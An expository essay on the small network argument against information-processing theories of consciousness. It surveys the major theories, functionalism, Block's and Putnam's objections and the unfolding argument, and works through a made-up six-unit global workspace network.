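# The small network problem for theories of consciousness

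## What information-processing theories of consciousness claim

The small network problem is an objection to scientific theories that explain consciousness by what a system does with information, or by how its parts are connected, regardless of what the system is made of. A handful of artificial neurons can often do the same thing with information, or have the same kind of connections, but few people believe that such a small network has experiences. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner named the objection the small network argument in 2007. Whether it works depends a good deal on whether the theories are about human brains or about all systems.

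### Experience, and a way to study it

A system is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it has experiences, or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that system. A person with a headache is conscious in this sense, and an aspirin presumably is not. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from other things people mean by the word, such as the ability to report what one has seen.

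Researchers can study experience experimentally, for example with visual masking. An experimenter flashes a small arrow, the prime, and follows it with a larger arrow, the mask, which has a gap in the middle. If the timing is right, people see only the larger arrow. They press a button for the direction in which it points, and they respond faster if the unseen arrow pointed the same way and slower if it pointed the other way. In *Different time courses for visual perception and action priming*, Vorberg, Mattler and colleagues (2003) compared how visible such primes were with how much they changed the speed of people's responses. They found that the priming effect had the same time course whether or not people could report the primes. In a later experiment, *Subliminal action priming modulates the perceived intensity of sensory action consequences*, the prime stayed on the screen for 17 milliseconds,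 and the mask followed 33 milliseconds after the prime disappeared. To check that a prime is invisible, researchers give people a separate task of detecting or naming it, which *Dos and don’ts in response priming research* calls prime identification.

The brain therefore processes the arrow whether or not the person sees it. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, call this a paradigm case, meaning one with a conscious and an unconscious version that researchers can compare. Nobody sees the prime when the interval between prime and mask is short, and everybody sees it when the interval is long. At some interval in between, people see it on about half the trials, although the screen shows the same thing each time. Whatever differs in the brain between the trials where they see it and the trials where they don't is a candidate for what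 makes the prime conscious. When somebody looks at two raised fingers and then at five, her experience also changes, but she is conscious throughout, so the change doesn't help researchers find out why she is conscious at all.

### Five theories

In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, advocates of four of the theories below each describe their theory in their own words. The paper grew out of a public debate in 2022. The attention schema theory was not part of that debate, and the account of the theory here follows Doerig and colleagues, who are critics.

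The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed **global workspace theory**, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a neural version of it. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, most of them unconsciously. Their results compete for a central store of limited capacity, the global workspace, which broadcasts the winning result to all the other processes. The person is conscious of that result. In masking, a person sees the arrow when its signal enters the workspace, and the mask prevents this by keeping the signal out. Dehaene calls consciousness a computational property and thinks that machines could in principle have the architecture behind it.

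**Attention schema theory.** Michael Graziano's theory starts from attention, the selection of some of the brain's signals for deeper processing. People keep track of what others are attending to, partly by watching their eyes, and the brain does this using a simplified model. The model leaves out the neurons and represents attention as something ethereal inside the other person. When the brain applies the same model to its own attention, the model is called the attention schema, and according to the theory it is why people believe they have an ineffable inner experience. Doerig and colleagues class the theory as illusionist because it explains why people believe they have something extra and non-physical, when on this view they do not.

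**Recurrent processing theory.** When light from a picture reaches the eye, signals first run forwards through the visual areas of the brain, and each stage picks out more complex features. Victor Lamme holds that this forward sweep is unconscious, however far it gets. The later stages then send signals back to the earlier ones, and this recurrent processing binds the separate features into one scene. It occurs in awake animals and disappears under anaesthesia. Lamme's main claim is that recurrence within the visual areas might be enough for an experience. On his view, the person already sees the picture before recurrence spreads to the front of the brain and allows her to report it.

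**Higher-order theory**, which the philosopher David Rosenthal developed, holds that a perception is conscious only when the system also represents itself as having it. A person in a masking experiment represents herself as seeing the mask but does not represent herself as seeing the prime, so she is conscious only of the mask. Supporters disagree about how much the higher-order representation has to contain. Some think it is as rich as the experience. In the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming's model, it does little more than track how reliable the perceptual signal is, so it would be much easier to build.

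**Integrated information theory.** Unlike the other theorists, Giulio Tononi begins with properties that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified and specific, and asks what a physical system would need to account for them. His answer is that its parts must affect one another in a way that goes beyond what they do separately, and a number, Φ, measures how far beyond. The theory equates Φ with the amount of consciousness. Where several overlapping systems have some Φ, only the one with the most is conscious. A network whose signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero, however clever its behaviour. Melanie Boly, who speaks for the theory in the debate, denies that an experience is a computation or a function, so "information-processing theory" is a slightly awkward label. The theory still belongs in the group because its condition for consciousness is about how parts connect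 and affect one another, and it gives neurons no special place.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

If a cinema admits everyone with a ticket and also admits its staff without one, a ticket is sufficient for getting in but not necessary. If staff need tickets too and the film is for adults only, a ticket is necessary but not sufficient, because a ten-year-old with a ticket can't get in. If the cinema admits everyone with a ticket and nobody else, a ticket is both necessary and sufficient.

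The small network argument applies only to theories that claim a mechanism is sufficient for consciousness, meaning that *any* system with that mechanism is conscious. If a theory claims only that broadcasting is necessary for consciousness, a broadcasting device with no experiences is not a counterexample.

Some theories plainly state a sufficient condition for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues summarise higher-order theory as claiming that a mental state is conscious if and only if the right higher-order representation accompanies it. On their reading of integrated information theory, a system is in a conscious state if and only if its Φ is above zero. Lamme uses the word "sufficient" about recurrence in the visual cortex, but it is unclear whether he would say the same of recurrence anywhere. Other approaches make no such claim. For example, Anil Seth, writing in Mudrik and colleagues,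 describes predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, as a general theory of brain and mind that does not yet give necessary and sufficient conditions for experience.

### From a difference in the brain to a claim about everything

The experiments behind these theories cannot establish a sufficiency claim by themselves. For example, Dehaene cites an experiment in which Pieter Roelfsema and his team recorded from neurons in macaque monkeys while showing them a dot so faint that the monkeys only sometimes saw it. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported a dot. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly became strongly active only when the monkeys reported one, including times when there was no dot. Dehaene takes this as support for the global workspace. Lamme would reply that much of the activity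 at the front has to do with reporting, and that the experience itself happens further back.

Even on Dehaene's reading, the experiment shows only that the jump makes the difference between seeing the dot and missing it in an awake monkey whose brain is otherwise working normally. It does not show what the jump would do without the rest of the brain, which was present on every trial. The same problem would arise at the adults-only cinema on a night when everyone in the queue was over eighteen. Tickets would perfectly separate the people who got in from those who didn't, but watching the queue would not show what happens to a child with a ticket.

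Comparisons of seen and unseen stimuli support, at most, a claim about what makes the difference in a human or monkey brain, because both conditions involve a working brain. More trials of the same kind, or other ways of making things invisible, will not change this.

The claim that anything with a certain kind of information processing is conscious rests mostly on identifying consciousness with that processing. If consciousness is the broadcasting of information, in the way that water is H₂O, then there is consciousness wherever there is broadcasting, and no further experiment on radios or insects is needed. This identification has a respectable motive, since a theory limited to the human brain cannot settle whether an octopus is conscious. Such a theory may not even cover all humans. Doerig and colleagues reproduce a brain scan of a patient who lives a normal life despite strongly reduced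 brain volume, and they point out how hard it is to apply theories about particular brain regions to him. A similar problem arises if consciousness depends on loops between the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain) and the cortex, because some animals have no thalamus. The natural answer is that something else in the animal might do the same job, which makes the theory about that job rather than about the thalamus.

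### Functionalism and multiple realizability

That answer rests on functionalism, the philosophical view that what makes something a particular mental state is what it does, not what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains the view by contrasting mousetraps with diamonds. Functionalists think minds are like mousetraps, which can be a spring on a piece of wood, glue, or a box, as long as they catch mice. A diamond, however, has to be carbon with a certain crystal structure, and an equally hard and clear stone made of something else is a fake.

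A vending machine makes the idea more exact. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), describes one that sells a Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two internal states:

| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel goes in** | gives nothing, moves to state 2 | gives a Coke, moves to state 1 |
| **Dime goes in** | gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | gives a Coke and a nickel, moves to state 1 |

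State 2 amounts to having already received five cents. The table fully specifies what makes it state 2, without mentioning gears or circuits. Functionalists claim that a much longer table of the same sort, or something like one, would capture what it is to want something or to hurt, though none of them thinks that this machine wants a nickel.

Pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. On this account, a creature can be in pain if and only if it has a state that plays this role. That state may be some particular activity of nerve fibres in humans, and it might be something in silicon in a Martian. Philosophers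 use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical states can play, or realize, the same role. Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1967 to argue against the view that pain is one particular kind of brain state, which would require mammals, reptiles and octopuses to all share that state. Doerig and colleagues use a more familiar example, Microsoft Word, which is the same program to the person typing even when it runs on quite different computers and operating systems.

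Functionalists define a mechanism by its role, which lets them look for the same mechanism outside the brain. They have tended to think less about the fact that a role has no minimum size. If a workspace is described without specifying a number of specialised processes, two are enough. Integrated information theory rejects functionalism, because two systems that behave identically can have very different values of Φ. But it accepts any material with the right causal structure, and it has no minimum size either.

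### Liberalism and chauvinism

Block's paper is about the two ways a theory of mind can be wrong about which things have mental states. A theory is liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them.

Block's simplest case of liberalism uses a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist definition removes the words "pain" and "worry" but keeps the causal relations. This leaves two states. Skin damage causes the first, the first causes an "ouch" and the second state, and the second causes a wrinkled brow. Block remarks that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape recording of "ouch" and two states that fit this description, but the machine would not be in pain.

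To answer the objection that the toy theory is too simple and that the true theory of pain contains vastly more, Block imagines a system with the full functional organisation of a human being. Each of the billion people in China (the population at the time) gets a two-way radio and one simple instruction, equivalent to one entry in an enormous version of the vending machine's table. Together they control an artificial body for an hour. Functionalism implies that this system has experiences, which Block finds very hard to believe. He admits that intuitions about such things are fallible, and that a lump of grey tissue is not an intuitively plausible seat of experience either. But we know that we have brains and that we have experiences, he says, so we have an overwhelming reason to ignore the doubt about brains, and we have no reason of that kind to ignore it about the radios.

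A theory can avoid liberalism by requiring, say, that a system process information in the detailed way that human psychology describes. But it would then deny minds to Martians who trade with us, read our novels and enjoy our films, if their underlying psychology turned out to be quite different from ours. Block calls that crude human chauvinism. He discusses the same dilemma for a system's inputs and outputs. Describing them in terms of arms and legs excludes intelligent snakes, while a purely abstract description would include the economy of Bolivia if a rich eccentric manipulated it into the right pattern. Block doubts that any description can avoid both errors.

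Doerig and colleagues find much the same dilemma in higher-order theory. If a higher-order "thought" is just a second stage of processing that represents the first, then a simple two-stage computer program has conscious states. If it is a thought in the ordinary human sense, the program doesn't qualify, but proponents must then explain what makes something a thought and which creatures besides humans have thoughts.

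## The small network argument, premise by premise

### Where the argument comes from

Some theories of consciousness count systems even simpler than a two-stage computer program as candidates for consciousness. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) turned this into a general objection in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, published in *Neural Networks*. They considered features that researchers had recently proposed as the basis of consciousness, including recurrent processing, groups of neurons that fire in synchrony, competitions that one neuron wins at the expense of the others, and loops between perception and action. They argued that for each feature, there is a very small network that has it but is not conscious. For example, two neurons that send signals to each other are already a recurrent system.

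They offered the argument as a benchmark for models of consciousness, like the standard data sets that machine learning researchers use to compare programs. They did not mean it to show that consciousness is beyond the reach of science, a view they attribute to some philosophers and say they oppose. They were pessimistic about how the models would do, because they did not see how computational approaches could escape the argument without appealing to something vague or even mysterious.

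The comparison with machine learning makes the small network benchmark look a bit more reliable than it is. A data set of handwritten digits comes with the right answer for every image, so anyone can check how many a program gets wrong, but nobody has a list of which small networks are conscious. The benchmark works only if people can already tell that two connected neurons feel nothing.

### The premises

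Let F be the feature that a theory picks out, such as broadcasting or recurrence, and let a unit be one model neuron. The argument is then:

1. According to the theory, F is sufficient for consciousness.
2. A network of fewer than ten units has F.
3. That network is not conscious.
4. So F is not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory lacks something.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The network has F, so it would be conscious if every system with F were. It isn't conscious, so not every system with F is, even if all the others are.

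The facts about the network alone imply that F is not sufficient for consciousness. This is a problem for a theory only if the theory claims that F is sufficient. Take Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, on which experience involves a loop in which the brain's expectations and its incoming signals reinforce each other. As Herzog and colleagues note, Grossberg holds that all conscious states are resonant states, but he has not claimed that all resonant states are conscious. He can therefore agree that a tiny resonant network has no experiences. The network shows only that his theory is incomplete, because he has not yet said which resonant states are conscious.

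Since the argument is valid, a theorist who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. She can deny that she ever claimed F was sufficient in every system, perhaps because the mechanism produces consciousness only inside a suitable brain, or because her theory is only about brains. She can deny that the network has F, for example because a real workspace takes much more than a few units. Or she can accept that the network is conscious. If she denies that the network has F, she will usually have to state F more fully, and the critic can then look for the smallest network that has the fuller version. Critics can repeat the argument this way each time a theorist revises her theory.

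The argument would work with an unconscious system of any size, not just one with ten units, as long as it had F. Critics use small networks because it is easy to believe that such networks have no experiences. If the smallest network with some richer feature had fifty million units and could hold a conversation, the argument would still be valid, but far fewer people would be confident that the network was not conscious.

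The argument relies heavily on confidence that small networks are not conscious. Herzog and colleagues describe actual networks to support the premise that a small network can have F, but they offer hardly any argument that such a network is not conscious. In their summary they call these networks ones "to which one would not like to assign consciousness", which expresses reluctance but reports no finding. Doerig and colleagues later pointed out that there are no paradigm cases for small networks. Nobody can compare two neurons that see an arrow with the same two neurons missing it. They use this against people who think that small networks are conscious, since those people have no data for deciding which ones are. But the lack of data is just as much a problem for anyone who is sure that none are.

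### What a small network does not rule out

Even if F is not sufficient for consciousness, it can be part of a set of conditions that is. Herzog and colleagues do not doubt that recurrence, attention and complexity matter, but they think that such features are often "trivially necessary rather than sufficient". A beating heart, for example, is necessary for human consciousness, but knowing this does little to explain consciousness. Recurrence would be necessary in a similar way. A stimulus seems to take several hundred milliseconds to become conscious, and the electrical effect of a signal on a single neuron fades much sooner, so the signal has to go round a loop to last long enough. Recurrence would then be necessary for anything the brain does with a stimulus over several hundred milliseconds, whether or not the person is conscious of it.

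In a footnote, the authors say more exactly that these features are part of a minimal sufficient condition, meaning one with no redundant parts. If F and some further feature G are sufficient together, and neither is sufficient alone, then F and G form a minimal sufficient condition, and the small network has F without G. Having a ticket and being over eighteen form such a condition for getting into the adults-only cinema, so a ten-year-old who can't get in with his ticket doesn't show that tickets are irrelevant.

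The claim in the footnote is also weaker than the claim that recurrence is necessary for consciousness. Recurrence could be an essential part of how human brains produce experience even if some other conscious system managed without it. Herzog needed this distinction in 2019, when he co-wrote an argument against theories on which recurrence is necessary.

How much F explains about consciousness depends on what else is needed. Doerig and colleagues warn that the extra ingredient might explain more about consciousness than the mechanism it was meant to supplement. Oxygen, for example, is part of a sufficient condition for a house fire, but its presence alone doesn't explain why a house caught fire.

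### Four criteria and thirteen theories

By 2020 there were dozens of theories of consciousness, and most researchers were developing their own without comparing it with anyone else's. Doerig and colleagues thought the field lacked strict criteria, and they proposed four. The first is whether a theory addresses paradigm cases such as masking. The second is whether it is subject to the unfolding argument, which concerns networks that are wired differently but behave the same. The third pairs the small network argument with the large network argument, which is about how many conscious parts a brain would contain if tiny networks were conscious. The fourth, the other systems argument, requires a theory to specify which systems besides awake humans are conscious.

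Another assumption is that a theory's mechanism must be necessary and sufficient to explain the data about consciousness. This requirement is weaker than it looks, because a theory could explain every result about masking and sleep in humans without implying anything about a thermostat. The small network criterion therefore requires more than an explanation of the data, since it covers systems from which there are no data.

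They applied the criteria to thirteen theories. The table gives the main objections that they raise to each.

| Theory | What it ties consciousness to | Objections in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Darwinism | groups of neurons that fire together and bind information into one percept | does not address paradigm cases |
| Orchestrated objective reduction | quantum events inside neurons | does not address paradigm cases |
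| Integrated information theory | Φ above zero | unfolding argument; small network argument |
| Recurrent processing theory | signals from later stages back to earlier ones | unfolding argument; small network argument |
| Global workspace theory | broadcasting | small network argument |
| Adaptive resonance theory | expectations and input that reinforce each other | small network argument; on some readings also the unfolding argument |
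| Higher-order theory | a system's representation of its own mental states | small network argument or other systems argument, depending on the reading |
| Predictive processing | predictions of sensory input | small network argument or other systems argument, depending on the reading |
| Attention schema theory | a model of attention | other systems argument; small network argument if the model has a simple computational definition |
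| Sensorimotor theory | a grasp of how sensations change as one moves | other systems argument; small network argument if a simple loop is enough |
| Thalamocortical loops theory | rhythmic activity between the thalamus and the cortex | other systems argument |
| NMDA theory | a type of synapse, or junction between neurons | other systems argument |
| Antonio Damasio's theory of the self | the brain's representation of the body interacting with its other representations | other systems argument |

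If a theory's sorting depends on how the theory is read, its mechanism is loosely defined and it faces the same dilemma as higher-order theory. The authors suspect that such theories may not be able to avoid both objections at once.

Doerig and colleagues call the sorting their own interpretation and say they want it to start a discussion. They worked from a typical version of each theory rather than the latest one, and they don't think a theory should be thrown out because it does badly. The caution is justified. For example, predictive processing is on the list, although Anil Seth does not yet claim that it gives sufficient conditions. Doerig and colleagues rely mainly on another group's version, which identifies core aspects of consciousness with particular computations. In 2007, Herzog and colleagues thought that considerations like theirs applied to the NMDA theory, but the 2020 paper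 puts it with the theories that mostly avoid the small network argument. It is not obvious why, since one could connect two neurons with the right type of synapse and ask the same question.

Some of the theorists concerned responded favorably. Naccache (2020), who has worked on the neural version of global workspace theory since 2001, congratulated the authors and acknowledged that his own theory's good showing might partly explain his enthusiasm. He also proposed a way for the theory to answer the small network argument.

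The criterion has a bigger difficulty, which the authors more or less state themselves. They write that any concrete model raises the question of whether a small system that implements it is conscious, and that this question is just the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why any physical process comes with experience at all. If that is right, no precise theory will meet the criterion until somebody solves the hard problem. A test that every precise theory fails can't help anyone choose between them, which was the purpose of having criteria.

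### The unfolding argument

The small network argument is easy to confuse with the unfolding argument, partly because Herzog is an author of both. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues against what it calls causal structure theories, which tie consciousness to the way a system's parts are connected. Its two examples are recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. As the authors read both theories, a network with loops is conscious, and a feedforward network, whose signals run in only one direction, never is.

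But a feedforward network can do the same job as one with loops. Suppose a unit keeps a signal going for ten steps by sending it back to itself. A row of ten units, each passing the signal to the next, keeps it going just as long without a loop. More generally, mathematicians have proved that networks of either kind are universal function approximators, which means that with enough units they can come as close as anyone likes to any rule for turning inputs into outputs. The feedforward version usually needs many more units, and the authors think brains have loops because they have to fit inside a skull.

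Suppose a surgeon replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives the same signals as the old tissue and sends the same signals in response, so the rest of her brain works as before. She says that the rain sounds like music, and she gets the same results as before in every hearing test. A causal structure theorist who accepts that she still consciously hears the rain has abandoned the theory. If he says that she doesn't, no hearing test can show whether he is right.

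Doerig and colleagues reach the general conclusion from four premises:

- The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to people's reports of their experiences.
- For any network with loops, there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs.
- No experiment can distinguish the two networks without looking inside them.
- Researchers can't treat a type of brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because how brain activity relates to consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

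They conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. A network's Φ can also be raised without changing its output. One could insert into a feedforward network a device with a very high Φ that changes the signals by some reversible function g, followed by a feedforward network that applies the inverse, g⁻¹. Since g⁻¹(g(y)) = y, the final output is unchanged, but Φ can be as high as one likes. Using a similar construction, they describe a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it experiences the smell of ham.

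Critics have attacked nearly every step of this argument. One worry is that it would make too many theories untestable. A gigantic lookup table, with a stored response to every possible input, could behave the same as a system with a global workspace. So if identical behaviour makes theories about wiring untestable, it seems to do the same to theories about what happens between input and output, including global workspace theory. Doerig and colleagues think global workspace theory is safe because an unfolded network can still broadcast. They sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next, and other processes can read the contents at any layer. This deals with feedforward networks, but less clearly with the lookup table.

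The unfolding argument and the small network argument need different premises. The woman with the implant behaves exactly like a person, and the unfolding argument doesn't require anyone to decide whether she consciously hears the rain. A network of two units hardly behaves at all, and the small network argument depends on the judgement that it isn't conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory accept that two units in a loop are conscious, which answers the small network argument but doesn't help with the implant. Global workspace theorists can handle the implant, because broadcasting survives in it, but they have a problem with small networks, because a tiny workspace also broadcasts. A theorist who follows the 2019 paper's advice to explain consciousness by function instead of wiring will then have to deal with the small networks in the 2020 paper.

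### Rocks, walls and programs

Hilary Putnam, who had used multiple realizability to support functionalism in 1967, later argued that functionalism attributes minds to far too many things. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as Block's vending machine, and an open system is one that outside influences can affect. Shagrir's *computation implementation cognition* pairs this with John Searle's claim that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word processor. Both claims threaten the view, summarised in Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), that the mind is the program and the brain is the hardware. If a rock implements every program, it implements the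 one in a human brain, so on that view it should have a mind too.

A simple traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Over four seconds, a rock also passes through four physical states, which differ slightly because the rock warms up or a lorry shakes it. We can label the rock's state in the first second "red", in the second "green", in the third "amber" and in the fourth "red" again. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the traffic light. With other labels, it could match the sequence of any other automaton.

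Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of what it takes to implement a computation. On his account, the system has to be built so that it would reliably move to the right next state from any of its states and for any input, so a matching history is not enough. The traffic light will also turn green after red tomorrow, but there is no reason to expect anything similar of the rock. An arbitrary object is extremely unlikely to meet this requirement for an automaton as complex as a human mind.

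A small network meets Chalmers's requirement. If two units excite each other, stimulating either one reliably activates the other, however we label their states. The requirement therefore excludes the rock but not the small network. A global workspace theorist who insists on billions of units can answer the small network argument but not Putnam's, because if Putnam is right, the rock implements an automaton with billions of parts as easily as it implements a traffic light. Putnam's argument has little force, however, against integrated information theory, which is about how physical parts affect one another, not which program they run.

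### A billion people with radios

In Block's thought experiment, the people of China actually follow their instructions, so an account of implementation like Chalmers's does not exclude them. Many people first object that a two-unit network lacks memory, planning, language and nearly everything else that minds have. That may be a good answer to the small network argument, but it does not answer Block, because his billion people with radios together do everything a brain does. A functionalist who thinks that two units feel nothing *because* they do so little should expect Block's system to feel something.

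A functionalist might exclude Block's population by ruling that no conscious system can have other conscious beings as parts. That rule doesn't exclude a network of two connected neurons, unless single neurons are conscious. She might also reasonably say that intuitions about the population are worth little, because nobody can picture a billion people exchanging messages at the required speed. But two neurons are easy to picture, so she would need a separate reason to distrust her intuition about the network.

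Block's case is also more ambitious, because it targets functionalism in general, including any future version that describes human psychology in complete detail. The small network argument applies only to theories as they have actually been stated, so it depends heavily on how little each theory's stated conditions require.

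## How few parts are enough to satisfy each theory

### The networks of 2007

Several theories set conditions for consciousness that two or three neurons can meet. The simplest example from Herzog and colleagues is a pair of neurons that excite each other. If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, this pair must be conscious.

In Lamme's theory, recurrent processing also binds separate features into one scene. But a primitive kind of binding needs no more neurons than the two in the loop. If the first neuron responds to red things and the second to round things, a red ball excites both. Each then strengthens the other, and the pair responds more strongly than it would to something red and something round at different times. Anyone who denies that this is real binding has to explain what more is required.

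Some theories tie consciousness to neurons that oscillate or fire in synchrony. For these, Herzog and colleagues offer three interconnected neurons that fire together.

Seven neurons are enough to implement Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory. Three receive input, and three more compete with one another. Each competing neuron stands for a learned pattern, and the one whose pattern best fits the input suppresses its rivals. The winning neuron then sends signals back to the input neurons that belong to its pattern. If these signals agree with the input, the two reinforce each other and the activity settles into a resonant state. The seventh neuron controls how close the agreement has to be, which Grossberg calls vigilance. According to Herzog and colleagues, these seven neurons are enough for learning, and also for the kind of working memory that J. G. Taylor linked to consciousness. Grossberg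 doesn't claim that all resonant states are conscious, so the network is a counterexample only to a version of the theory that adds that claim.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory ties consciousness to loops between perception and action. A thermostat made of two neurons satisfies a simple version of it. One neuron registers the temperature and excites the second, which switches the heater. The second neuron sends nothing back to the first, but the heater changes the temperature that the first registers, so the loop runs through the room. The theories therefore disagree even about pairs of neurons, because the thermostat has no recurrence inside it and the two neurons that excite each other don't act on anything.

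O'Regan and Noë require more than a loop, because they think consciousness arises when attention and planning are involved. For example, a driver on a familiar road steers automatically and consciously sees a traffic sign only when she has to think about her route. Herzog and colleagues reply that attention needs only one extra input, from a second group of neurons that could be very small, but they don't describe a small network that plans a route. The largest of their small counterexamples has nine neurons and meets a proposed measure of complexity.

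### A workspace with six units

Global workspace theory has more parts than any of these, so it is a better test of whether a few neurons can satisfy a detailed theory. Doerig and colleagues think that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace are enough. They don't give equations, but it isn't hard to write some down. The following network is a made-up illustration, not a published model. It has six units:

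- S₁ and S₂ are sensory units. S₁ responds to a light on the left, and S₂ to a light on the right.
- W₁ and W₂ are the workspace. W₁ receives the signal from S₁, and W₂ the signal from S₂.
- R and M are receivers, one for responses and one for memory. Both read W₁ and W₂.

The workspace units start at 0, and at each step W₁ changes by this rule:

next W₁ = S₁ + 1.3·W₁ − 1.2·W₂ − 0.2

W₁'s sensory signal and its own previous activity raise its activity, and it loses activity when W₂ is active. The rule also subtracts a constant 0.2, which removes very weak activity. W₂ follows the same rule with the numbers 1 and 2 swapped. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

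The receivers are simpler. R takes the value W₁ − W₂, and the device presses a left button when R rises above 0.5 and a right button when R falls below −0.5. M keeps a running average of the same difference, so it holds a slowly fading trace of what was in the workspace.

Suppose that both lights come on and the left one is slightly brighter, so that S₁ is 0.6 and S₂ is 0.5. The workspace then goes through these values:

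| Step | W₁ | W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.876 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

At step 2, for example, W₁ is 0.6 + 1.3 × 0.40 − 1.2 × 0.30 − 0.2 = 0.56. The two signals compete, and a small difference in brightness becomes an all-or-nothing difference in the workspace. The workspace then broadcasts the winning signal, on the smallest possible scale, to both receivers, so the device presses the left button and M starts to store a trace.

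If both lights now go off, W₁ comes to 1.3 × 1 − 0.2 = 1.1, which counts as 1, and W₂ stays at 0, so the activity sustains itself after its cause has gone.

If a dim light instead sets S₁ to 0.3 for a single step, W₁ rises to 0.1 and then drops back to 0. S₁ has registered the light, but the device doesn't press a button. In the theory's terms, the device has processed the light unconsciously.

The threshold between the two outcomes is a W₁ of about 0.67, because without input or competition, W₁ grows only if 1.3·W₁ − 0.2 is larger than W₁. A dim light can raise W₁ above this threshold if it lasts long enough. When S₁ stays at 0.3 for four steps, W₁ reaches 0.62 and fades once the light goes off. After five steps, W₁ reaches 0.90 and then climbs to 1 even after the light goes off.

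The network has a crude form of priming. If two equally bright lights come on, with S₁ and S₂ both at 0.5, each workspace unit settles at about 0.33 and the device does nothing. But if the dim flash on the left comes one step earlier, the leftover 0.1 in W₁ breaks the tie, and W₁ reaches 1 three steps later. The flash was too weak to take over the workspace, but it determined the response, much as an invisible arrow affects people's responses in a masking experiment.

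A published network of the same size already explains a real experiment on consciousness. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, such as a cat to one and a house to the other. People see only one picture at a time, switching between them every few seconds. Doerig and colleagues reproduce Wilson's six-neuron network from 2003, which explains this switching. They insist that it is a model of rivalry and not of consciousness, because a theory of consciousness also has to explain masking, sleep and the other paradigm cases. That is a fair requirement for a theory, but it does little to exclude small networks. The illustration above has rough counterparts of a detection threshold, priming and competition between stimuli, and few people will think that these make it more conscious.

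### What the six units leave out

A workspace theorist could reasonably call the illustration a caricature. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, start from Baars's idea of many specialised processes that exchange information through a workspace of limited capacity. In their version, workspace neurons also have long connections to and from many distant areas, produce a succession of internal states without outside input, and mobilise lower areas from the top down. On a strict reading, this top-down influence means that the workspace's current contents control attention and so help determine what enters it next.

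The table compares the six-unit network with these features and gives the number of units that each missing one would take.

| Feature | In the six-unit network | Extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between signals | yes | none |
| Self-sustaining activity above a threshold | yes | none |
| Broadcasting to other processes | yes, to two | none |
| Limited capacity | in name only: it holds one signal out of two | two for each further signal |
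| Many specialised processes | in name only: there are four, and they process very little | at least one for each further process |
| Exchange of information between processes | no: S₁ and S₂ only send, R and M only receive | none, only new connections |
| A succession of contents | no: the first winner stays for good | one |
| Control of attention by the workspace's contents | no | two |

The most obvious defect is that one signal cannot replace another. Once W₁ is at 1, even the brightest possible light on the right gives W₂ a value of 1 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, which counts as 0, so no later signal could enter the workspace. Adding a single slow unit would solve this, if it built up while W₁ or W₂ was active and inhibited them both. After the light went off, the slow unit would clear the workspace for the next signal. Random fluctuations in W₁ and W₂ could then start activity without any light,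 and would require no additional units.

One could add control of attention by giving each sensory unit a new unit that turns its signal up or down, and letting W₁ and W₂ drive these two new units. If the left light is a cue that something is about to happen on the right, W₁ could turn up the signal from S₂. Connections from M back to W₁ and W₂ would let memory put things into the workspace as well as read from it. The network would then have nine units, still fewer than the ten in the small network argument.

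The two conditions that the network meets only in name would be harder to satisfy fully. Limited capacity means little when there are only two signals to hold, since even a light switch can be in only one of two positions at a time. To hold one signal out of twenty, the network would need another eighteen sensory units and another eighteen workspace units. That makes 45 units in all, which is more than ten but still far fewer than the roughly 300 neurons in a nematode worm.

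A workspace theorist's best hope of ruling out small networks is the condition that there be many specialised processes, because a process that recognises faces or understands sentences may need an enormous number of units. But according to the theory these processes are unconscious, and it isn't obvious why making them more capable should make the system conscious. The theorist could answer that the signal has to be available for a wide range of uses, and that broadcasting to two receivers isn't really *global*. She would then need to say how wide the range has to be.

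### The theorists' own simulation

The workspace that Dehaene and Changeux simulated is larger than the illustration, but still small. Its basic component is a column of 120 model neurons, 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory, which represents a small piece of cortex and the part of the thalamus connected to it. The model has four levels, from an area near the senses up to the highest association areas, with two competing columns at each level, for a total of eight columns and 960 neurons.

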